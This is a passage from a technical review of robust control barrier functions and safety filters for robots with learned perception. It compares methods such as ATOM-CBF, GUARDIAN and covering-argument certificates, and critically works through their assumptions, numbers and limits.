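where n is the number of training images taken within a distance γ of that state. The first term covers how much the state varies within that distance, and the second covers noise in the labels. If Lγ is 0.05 and σ is 0.5, tolerating an error of 0.2 requires at least 12 nearby images, and tolerating only 0.1 requires more than 100. Images should therefore be densest where the tolerable error is smallest. Dean and colleagues derive the model from a method that averages nearby examples. They present it as a simplification and do not prove it for neural networks.

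### The simulated Segway

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. Two safety functions together limited its pitch angle and how fast that angle changed. In the first test, they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured angle. The vehicle left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the robust one.

In the second test, the error came from a learned perception system. A virtual camera recorded the vehicle fifteen times a second, and a regression model estimated its position and pitch angle from the images. The training set held 800 labelled images from a grid of positions and angles, with random noise added to the labels. From the same starting state, with ε = 0.2, the vehicle again left the safe set under the ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter.

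The result supports the method but does not confirm the theorem's guarantee. Dean and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slopes between neighbouring points on a sampled grid. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed limit of 0.2 (it was 0.183 in the ordinary run). The vehicle stayed safe anyway, perhaps because the penalty covers a worst case that did not arise. The comparison uses one plotted run per filter, so it gives no failure rate.

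### The cost of a fixed error bound

A single ε must bound the perception error for the worst image the robot will ever receive, and single Lipschitz constants must hold where the functions change fastest, so the filter is stricter than necessary everywhere else. In a master's thesis, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, van Dolderen (2025) measured the effect by sending a simulated robot through gaps between obstacles. The robot was 1.41 m across its diagonal, and the table shows how much wider than that the gap had to be with each filter.

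| Filter | Course with six gaps | Cluttered space |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε, global Lipschitz constants | 0.97 m | 1.08 m |
| Local ε, global Lipschitz constants | 0.45 m | 0.41 m |
| Local ε, local Lipschitz constants | 0.34 m | 0.34 m |

Most of the improvement came from the local error bound, which was smaller where the robot had good sensor coverage. Even so, only the last filter let the robot reach its goal. When van Dolderen raised the maximum sensor noise by half, that filter blocked the robot as well.

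Part of the last improvement also weakens the guarantee. When the robot stops making progress in a narrow gap, the program ignores the steepest of the sampled slopes and lowers the speed limit. Van Dolderen argues that using all the slopes restores the worst-case guarantee, but all the slopes are still only sampled estimates.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, remove ε from the filter altogether. They treat a wrong estimate as a wrong action. If the controller would output one action at the true state and outputs another at the estimate, the difference d can lower the score's rate of change by at most ‖Lgh‖·‖d‖. Their robust control barrier function (R-CBF) therefore uses the margin

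γ₁·‖Lgh(x̂)‖ + γ₂·‖Lgh(x̂)‖²

in place of the Lipschitz penalty. If ‖d‖ stays at or below γ₁, the system stays in the safe set. If ‖d‖ is larger, the system stays in a somewhat larger set. With α(h) = h, both γ values at 1 and ‖d‖ at most 1.4, for example, a system that starts in the safe set never scores below −0.04.

This filter can run without an error bound, but the bound is needed to tell which of the two guarantees applies. The size of d also depends on how steeply the controller reacts to the estimate. Raising γ₁ and γ₂ can make the controller steeper, so beyond some point, increasing the margin reduces the size of error it protects against. In one simulation with both values at 2 and a small error, the robot stayed near the middle of its corridor instead of following its planned path. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts the two values as the robot moves, using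 an error bound that varies with the state.

If actions are unlimited, every ordinary control barrier function is also an R-CBF. This is an advantage over the measurement-robust condition, which a valid barrier function can fail when ε is too large, as in the corridor example.

### ATOM-CBF

An error bound ε measured on familiar images may be far too small for unfamiliar ones. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) keeps the measurement-robust condition but uses the perception network's uncertainty to recompute ε for every measurement.

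They use two kinds of uncertainty score. The first is the variance among the outputs of a deep ensemble, which consists of five networks trained from different random starting weights. The second, SCOD, needs only one network and compares the network's sensitivity at an input with its sensitivity on the training data.

To convert an uncertainty score into an error bound ε, Yun and Azizan take examples with known true states and divide each error by its score. They use the largest ratio for each state variable as its conversion factor. For a simulated race car, the two factors with SCOD combine to 0.041. Multiplying this by the average score on familiar data, 4.28, gives an ε of 0.18. Scores on unfamiliar data were about 2.5 times as high, which gives an ε of about 0.44.

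The race car had to drive past an obstacle, which its perception network located from a laser scan. The network was trained on circular obstacles with a radius of up to 0.5 m. The test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m, and each filter was tested in 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
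| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble's scores rose at least tenfold on the new shapes, so its ε became too large for the car to move past the obstacle.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot used camera images. Its network was trained on a sphere in clear light and tested on a cube in a washed-out scene resembling fog. The controller was designed to steer at the obstacle. The ordinary filter failed in 97 of 100 runs, while neither version of ATOM-CBF had a collision. But the robot had no goal to reach, so a filter that simply stopped it would have scored just as well.

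Yun and Azizan describe the assurance as empirical, which fits their results. With SCOD, the true distance to the obstacle lay within the computed error interval only 20.6% of the time, and the true heading 54.4% of the time. The theorem's main assumption failed in most time steps, so the theorem cannot explain the absence of collisions.

The Lipschitz constants were too low as well. The safety function compares the car's heading with the angle that the obstacle fills. That angle changes faster as the car nears the circle drawn around the obstacle, so no finite constant covers the whole safe set. Yun and Azizan used a sampled L_αh of 4, but for a circle with a radius of 1 m, the slope is already about 8.9 at 1.1 m from the centre. The controller that proposed the car's actions also had the exact position, so this experiment did not test how perception errors affect the policy.

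More fundamentally, the method depends on the network's uncertainty score being high when its prediction is wrong. Before computing the conversion factors, Yun and Azizan discard examples with unusual uncertainty scores, because a few wrong predictions with low scores would make the factors very large. When they kept nearly all these examples, the factor for distance more than doubled and the success rate with SCOD fell from 96.1% to 28.3%. Wrong predictions with low scores are plausible with rendered views, because a candy drawn 5 mm out of place still looks like an ordinary candy and may not raise the score.

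### GUARDIAN

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, replace the Lipschitz penalty with a direct check of every state that the robot might be in. They designed the filter for attacks that change each pixel by at most a set amount. At each time step it does the following:

1. A verification program computes lower and upper limits on the state estimates that the perception network could produce from any image within the allowed change.
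2. The filter widens these limits by the network's largest error on unaltered images. The result is a box that contains the true state.
3. For the proposed action, the filter finds the lowest safety value that any state in the box could lead to, under the worst disturbance. The value function comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.
4. If that lowest value is at least zero, the action passes. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the highest worst-case value.

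In the scalar example, the box runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If the robot's top speed is 1 and the filter acts every 0.1 seconds, the robot cannot reach zero before the next check, even from 0.3. GUARDIAN therefore lets it move left at full speed, whereas the measurement-robust filter limits its leftward speed to 0.3. GUARDIAN intervenes later because it checks only whether the next state is still recoverable.

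The guarantee also assumes that, near the edge of the safe set, the value function is smooth and one direction of control is safe for all the states in question. It further assumes that the box is small enough that any state in it that could become unsafe lies in such a region. The proof covers a single control input. If pushing one way helps every state in the box, the strongest push that way is at least as good for the true state as any other action, so the filter does not need to identify the true state.

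Rober, Rose and How tested this on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 m/s and estimated its position from runway images. An attack that changed pixel values by up to 0.021 steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but not when GUARDIAN was running. For a short stretch the box extended past the runway's edge, but the filter commanded a hard right turn, and none of 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the images left the runway. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds.

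Another simulation, with a single state variable, compared GUARDIAN with the measurement-robust filter under the same limits on the state. GUARDIAN allowed the system closer to the boundary. With twice the measurement error, the measurement-robust filter no longer had any acceptable action, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe.

These tests were small, with runway images of 8 × 16 pixels. The value function also needs a grid over the state space, which limits the method to a few state variables. A per-pixel limit suits an attack better than a rendering artifact. A missing candy changes some pixels by 0.3, and allowing every pixel to change by that much would probably make the box too large to be useful.

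### Obstacles that a robot can pass on either side

GUARDIAN's assumption of one safe direction fails when an obstacle is straight ahead. If the box of possible states extends to both sides of the robot's path, the robot should turn left in some of those states and right in others. Rober, Jia and How (2026) found in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that in this situation GUARDIAN often left a simulated robot stuck in front of the obstacle and sometimes let it collide.

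Their alternative takes the worst case over the box only for the terms that do not involve the action:

(lowest value of Lfh(s) + α(h(s)) over all s in the box) + Lgh(x̂)·u ≥ 0

The filter computes the action's effect, Lgh, from the estimate alone, so it does not account for an error in Lgh. In the corridor, this means it acts as if the robot were on the estimated side. With the robot at 0.5, an estimate of −0.5 and a possible error of 1, the condition requires a speed of at least 1.25 to the right, towards the nearer wall. Rober, Jia and How add a check on the chosen action, which bounds the harm that an error in Lgh could do. The check fails in this example, so the filter at least does not falsely certify the action as safe.

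They also trained a network to supply the margin, which is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee. In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights with the larger of two reported errors, the ordinary filter had safety violations in 17.7%, the R-CBF with adjusted margins in 15.7%, and both new filters in none. A real four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted collided in three of ten runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the learned margin, though ten runs are too few to establish the difference.

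### What each method has to assume

All these methods need a model of how actions change the state. They differ mainly in what they assume about the error.

| Method | Assumption about the error | Other requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust filter | Never exceeds a known ε | Three Lipschitz constants | Stays in the safe set |
| R-CBF | None to run the filter, a bound to know the guarantee | A controller that does not react too steeply | Safe set for small errors, a larger set for larger ones |
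| ATOM-CBF | Grows in step with the uncertainty score | Three Lipschitz constants | None, only simulation results |
| GUARDIAN | Limited change per pixel, known error on unaltered images | A value function and one safe direction | Stays in the safe set |
| Worst-case drift filter | Known bound for each state variable | A search over the box at each step | Holds if the check on each action succeeds |

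TAIL-Safe has no model of the dynamics, so none of these filters would work with it directly. A latent filter such as LatentCBF does have a learned world model, and it compares scores at successive steps, so the constants for the derivative terms are unnecessary. Suppose that it requires the next score to be at least 90% of the present one, and that the latent vector may be wrong by δ. The error can change the predicted next score by up to L_V·L_f·δ and the required score by up to 0.9·L_V·δ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the value function and L_f that of the world model. The filter should therefore require

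next score − 0.9 · present score ≥ L_V · (L_f + 0.9) · δ

With L_V = 2.5 and L_f = 1.05, an action that holds the score steady at 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.05 on the left side of the inequality, which covers a perception error δ of only about 0.01. The sign of the same score would stay correct under an error of up to 0.2. Guaranteeing the barrier condition can thus require perception about twenty times more accurate than guaranteeing the sign, even if the world model's predictions are exact.

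## What makes a stable prediction correct

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a function's predictions can change between nearby inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictions match the world, which is what makes them correct. A function that always returns +1 is perfectly stable, yet useless in a safety filter because it gives safe and unsafe states the same value.

Let V(x) be the true safety value at the correct input x, and x̂ the input that the perception system reports. The total error then satisfies

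|Q(x̂) − V(x)| ≤ |Q(x̂) − Q(x)| + |Q(x) − V(x)|

The Lipschitz bound limits the perception term, |Q(x̂) − Q(x)|, to L·δ. The other term, |Q(x) − V(x)|, is the learning error, and it remains even if the image is perfect. Suppose the true value V(x) is −0.4 because the bag is about to spill. The constant function has a perception term of 0 and a learning error of 1.4. A network with L = 2.5 and δ = 0.02 has a perception term of at most 0.05, but its learning error could be just as large.

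Bounding the learning error requires comparing the network with something outside it, such as equations of motion or recorded outcomes. Any such comparison tests only a finite number of states, but here too Lipschitz constants can help, by extending the check to the states in between.

### The covering argument

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use this idea to prove that a learned control barrier function is valid. Say that some quantity q(x) must be non-negative at every state, and that its Lipschitz constant is L_q. Choose test points so that every state lies within a distance r of at least one of them, and check that each test point x_i satisfies

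q(x_i) ≥ L_q · r

q can fall by at most L_q·r between a test point and any state within r of it. If every state is within r of a test point and q is at least L_q·r at every test point, then q is non-negative everywhere. With L_q = 2.5 and r = 0.1, q must be at least 0.25 at every test point.

They start from recordings of an expert who keeps the system safe, and apply the argument to three conditions. The barrier function h must be positive around the recorded states, except those near the edge of the recorded region. It must be negative throughout a layer surrounding that region, so that the safe set cannot spread to states the expert never visited. The barrier condition must also hold, and the expert's action at each test point shows that a suitable action exists. As with the measurement-robust condition, capping the slope of h is not enough to bound L_q for the barrier condition.

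The function also needs some distance to fall from its positive margin to its negative one. In a two-dimensional example, Robey and colleagues used margins of 0.1 and 0.3. If h had a Lipschitz constant of 2.5, that distance would be at least 0.4 / 2.5 = 0.16. A smoother function therefore needs fewer test points but leaves a wider strip of safe states outside the safe set.

All the checks passed in that example, with r at about 0.017 for the recorded region and 0.033 for the surrounding layer. However, the researchers used the slope at each test point as the local Lipschitz constant. The function may be steeper elsewhere within r, so the checks are not strictly a proof. For a harder problem with two simulated aircraft and six state variables, they relied on test flights.

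Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, extend the argument to robots that see through a camera. They assume known limits on the errors in the state estimate and the dynamics model, and their barrier condition subtracts an allowance for each. The allowance for the dynamics is the length of the gradient of h multiplied by the model error, so a Lipschitz bound on h limits this allowance. With a bound of 2.5 and a model error of 0.04, the allowance is at most 0.1. But the Lipschitz bound does not provide the limits on the two errors, which have to be established separately.

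### How many test points it takes

The number of test points grows extremely fast with the number of inputs. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) gives the spacing for a regular grid with n inputs as 2r/√n. This spacing puts the centre of each cell, which is the state farthest from the grid points, exactly r from the corners. The next table applies the formula to inputs that each range from −1 to 1, with r = 0.1.

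| Number of inputs | Points along each axis | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 5,832 |
| 12 | 35 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 157 | 126 | 6 × 10³²⁹ |

At a million checks per second, the 12-input grid would take about 107,000 years. TAIL-Safe's Q has 157 inputs, and covering that space would take at least 10²⁸¹ test points, however they were arranged. This bound comes from dividing the volume of the whole space by the volume of the ball of radius 0.1 that each point covers.

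Random sampling has the same problem. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control*, a 2026 paper on a related kind of certificate, gives an error bound that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)) for N samples in d dimensions. Halving the bound therefore takes 32 times as many samples in 3 dimensions and 16,384 times as many in 12.

If the slack at the test points stays the same, halving the Lipschitz constant L_q doubles the permitted r, which cuts the number of points needed by a factor of about 8 in 3 dimensions and 4,096 in 12.

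Mulagaleti and Del Prete test fewer points deep inside the safe set, where the score can fall a long way in one step without the system leaving the set. For a system with two state variables, their formula requires r to be about 0.004 at the edge of the safe set but allows 0.11 where the score is 0.5. Testing in layers reduced the number of points from 2.1–2.8 million to 110,000–270,000. The certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, but the simple method they suggest only estimates it from samples.

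*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) connects the sampled states into triangles and makes the barrier function linear on each one. The allowance for untested states then depends on the size of each triangle, so the samples need to be dense only where the condition is hard to meet. The method can certify only safe sets whose boundary states move strictly inward. It was tested on systems with two state variables, and standard ways of building the triangles become difficult beyond six dimensions.

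Another approach computes upper and lower limits on the barrier condition over a whole region and splits the region when the limits are inconclusive. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to verify a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds. The hardest benchmark in the paper needed about three million regions and 36 minutes.

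The 157 inputs of TAIL-Safe's Q all depend on the positions of a few objects and one arm, so they do not vary independently. Robey and colleagues note that expert recordings can similarly confine the test points to a small part of the space. If real scenes produce feature vectors on a surface with perhaps ten dimensions, covering that surface would still take many test points but would be far more feasible than covering all 157 dimensions. However, a rendering artifact may push the features off the surface, where there would be no test points.

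### Li and colleagues' certificate

Li and colleagues, whose continuity theorem covers the reach-avoid value, certify a state by using the learned controller to propose a sequence of actions, then proving from the dynamics that those actions work. The proof does not use the learned value. It needs Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward function r and the constraint function c, but none for a neural network.

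The program first simulates a run from the estimated state x̄₀ without disturbances and records the actions. The robot's true starting state may differ from the estimate by up to ε_x, and a disturbance of up to ε_d may push it at every step. If the robot repeats the recorded actions, the distance between the true run and the simulated one after one step is at most

L_f · ε_x + L_d · ε_d

where L_f and L_d limit how strongly the next state depends on the present state and on the disturbance. The next step multiplies this whole distance by up to L_f and adds another L_d·ε_d. After t steps, the distance is therefore at most

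Δ_t = L_fᵗ · ε_x + L_d · ε_d · (1 + L_f + … + L_fᵗ⁻¹)

This defines a tube around the simulated run that contains every possible true run. With L_f = 1.05, ε_x = 0.1 and L_d·ε_d = 0.01, the tube's radius is 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.10 after 30.

Inside the tube, the reward is at least r(x̄_t) − L_r·Δ_t, and the constraint value is at least c(x̄_t) − L_c·Δ_t. Putting these lower limits into the definition of the reach-avoid value gives

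V(x₀) ≥ max over t of min{ γᵗ · (r(x̄_t) − L_r·Δ_t), the smallest γᵏ · (c(x̄_k) − L_c·Δ_k) for k from 0 to t }

for every true start x₀ within ε_x of the estimate. If the right-hand side is positive, the robot can reach the target safely from all of those starts, whatever the disturbance does within its limit.

This method can be applied to the one-dimensional system from the continuity theorem, whose target lies between −2, where the system fails, and −1. With an estimate of −0.5, an ε_x of 0.05 and a controller that always pushes left, the simulated run is at −1.467 after 50 steps and the tube has a radius of 0.405. The reward is then at least 0.467 − 0.405 = 0.062, and the constraint value is at least 0.533 − 0.405 = 0.128. With γ = 0.99, the lower bound on V is 0.038, which certifies every start between −0.55 and −0.45.

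From x = 0, the same calculation certifies nothing, even if the start is known exactly. When the simulated run reaches the middle of the target, the tube has a radius of 0.75, while the target extends only 0.5 to each side. The system can reach the target from x = 0, but the calculation can't certify this because it requires every possible run to be inside the target at the same step.

Li and colleagues also offer a tighter version that searches the tube for the worst state using second-order cone programming, a type of optimisation, and does not need the constants L_r and L_c. Both versions ran ten times a second. Both can also allow for perception error directly by certifying all states within 0.1 of the estimate together.

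In a simulated drone race, one drone had to overtake another and fly through a gate. The next table gives the learned controller's success rates under random disturbances in this race and in a simulated highway task.

| Starting states | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| From the learned safe set | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| From the set certified by cone programming | 100% | 100% |

The learned value was therefore positive at many starts from which the drone failed. Part of the improvement in the race comes from easier starts, since two other learned controllers also improved there, from 63% and 80% to 97% and 99%. Random disturbances are also milder than the worst case that the certificate covers.

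The researchers report that real drones succeeded from each of 50 starting points in the set certified by cone programming. They excluded a few crashes as outliers, attributing them to low batteries or to natural light that disrupted Vicon, the motion-capture system. The exclusions are reasonable for a test of the theorem, which assumes an accurate state estimate. But a tracking failure caused by natural light is a perception error, so the result does not show how the drones cope when perception errors exceed the assumed limit.

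The certificate requires known dynamics, a state we can write down (12 numbers for the two drones), and formulas for the target and the constraints. The Skittles arm has none of these. Its dynamics and constraint function are learned, so a tube computed from them would describe only the learned model's behavior.

### Wrong labels and imperfect simulators

A stable function also preserves the mistakes in its training data. Nakamura and colleagues state that even if the latent value function were solved perfectly, its assurance would reach no further than the recordings and labels from which the world model and the failure classifier learned. If someone labels images as safe because the spilled sweets are hidden behind the bag, and the network learns this mistake, its wrong prediction will stay the same for every input within the certified radius.

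A Lipschitz cap can reduce the effect of isolated labelling mistakes. If one image with a wrong target of +1 lies 0.1 from correctly labelled failures with a target of −1, fitting both targets would require a slope of 20. Under a cap of 2.5, their scores can differ by at most 0.25, so the many correct labels tend to outweigh the wrong one. If people make the same mistake on every similar image, there are no correct labels nearby and the cap does not help.

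Nakamura and colleagues could measure such errors for a simulated car with three state variables, because a grid calculation gives its exact safety value. They trained one safety function on the car's true state and another on images and the car's heading. The image-based function matched the sign of the exact solution almost as often as the state-based one did.

A simulator that differs from the real world causes a similar problem, as when TAIL-Safe's twin predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures. If the difference is known to be small, a controller can treat it as a disturbance. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use the covering argument to bound it. They compare a simple model with a detailed simulator at a grid of states and actions, and train a network to return at least the measured gap at every grid point.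 Between grid points, they add

L₁ · √(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_x · ε_x + L_u · ε_u

where ε_x and ε_u are the covering distances for states and actions, L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, and L_x and L_u are those of the gap itself.

For a wheeled robot with two position variables, the covering distances were 0.01 and 0.014, L₁ was 10, and L_x and L_u were estimated from sampled data as about 1. The added term is then about 0.20, larger than the network's own limits of 0.11 and 0.08 for the two directions. The robot moves at most 0.3 along each axis in one step, so the guaranteed limit on the gap can be as large as the whole movement. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half. The comparison was with another simulator, so the bound does not cover the difference between that simulator and a real robot.

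*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) makes explicit that a certificate for a learned controller is exactly as strong as the bound on the model error. If that bound holds with 95% probability, the certificate does too.

The covering argument can also fail for learned world models when there is contact. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) considers a model that is within ε of the true dynamics at a set of test points, where every state is within a distance ρ of some test point. If both the model and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, each can change by at most Lρ between a state and its nearest test point, so the error is at most ε + 2Lρ everywhere. The paper applies this to a simulated cart that can hit a wall. For functions with a constant of at most 5.77, the test points rule out an error as large as the one the wall causes. But the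 dynamics jump at the wall and have no finite constant there, so the certificate does not apply where the model is wrong. The cart's planner also rarely visits the region the certificate covers.

### Unfamiliar scenes

A Lipschitz bound permits almost any score far from the training data. With L = 2.5, for example, the score can change from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.8. The network still returns a single score that far from the data, and this score may be large and stable but have little to do with the scene.

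Nakamura and colleagues train their car's safety function on imagined runs that stay close to the recorded data. Each run starts from a real recorded image and lasts at most 25 steps, because the world model's predictions drift away from the data over longer runs. These limits make training more reliable, but they do not help the filter detect an unfamiliar scene during use. Unfamiliar scenes do not always cause errors, and the filter on the real arm worked with new bag colours and backgrounds.

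An uncertainty-aware latent safety filter adds a separate check for such scenes. One way to build it is to train an ensemble of world models and measure how much their predictions of the next latent vector disagree. If u(z,a) is the disagreement for latent vector z and action a, and κ is the largest acceptable disagreement, the filter replaces the constraint value l(z) with

min{ l(z), κ − u(z,a) }

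For example, with l = 0.6, κ = 0.3 and u = 0.5, the result is −0.2, so the filter treats the action as a failure even though the classifier does not detect one. Because the safety value accounts for future states, the filter also avoids states from which every action would eventually lead to unfamiliar states.

In TAIL-Safe, other scores can outweigh a low recognizability score. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.65, a view with visibility and graspability of 0.9 scores 0.07 above the threshold even if its recognizability is zero. A separate check avoids this problem when the filter takes a minimum, because a good grasp then cannot make up for an unfamiliar view.

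The disagreement score also needs a Lipschitz bound to keep the sign of the combined value stable. The minimum of two functions has a Lipschitz constant at most as large as the larger of their two constants, so a disagreement score without a bound can bring back the sensitivity that bounding the safety function removed. The threshold κ is also difficult to choose, because a low value makes the robot stop at harmless changes such as a new tablecloth, while a high value lets it continue in unfamiliar scenes.

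Like ATOM-CBF, such a filter fails when the models are confidently wrong. Models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake and therefore agree. For example, the recordings may include hundreds of bags that look just like the present one, so the models can agree even when the sweets inside this bag have shifted towards the opening.
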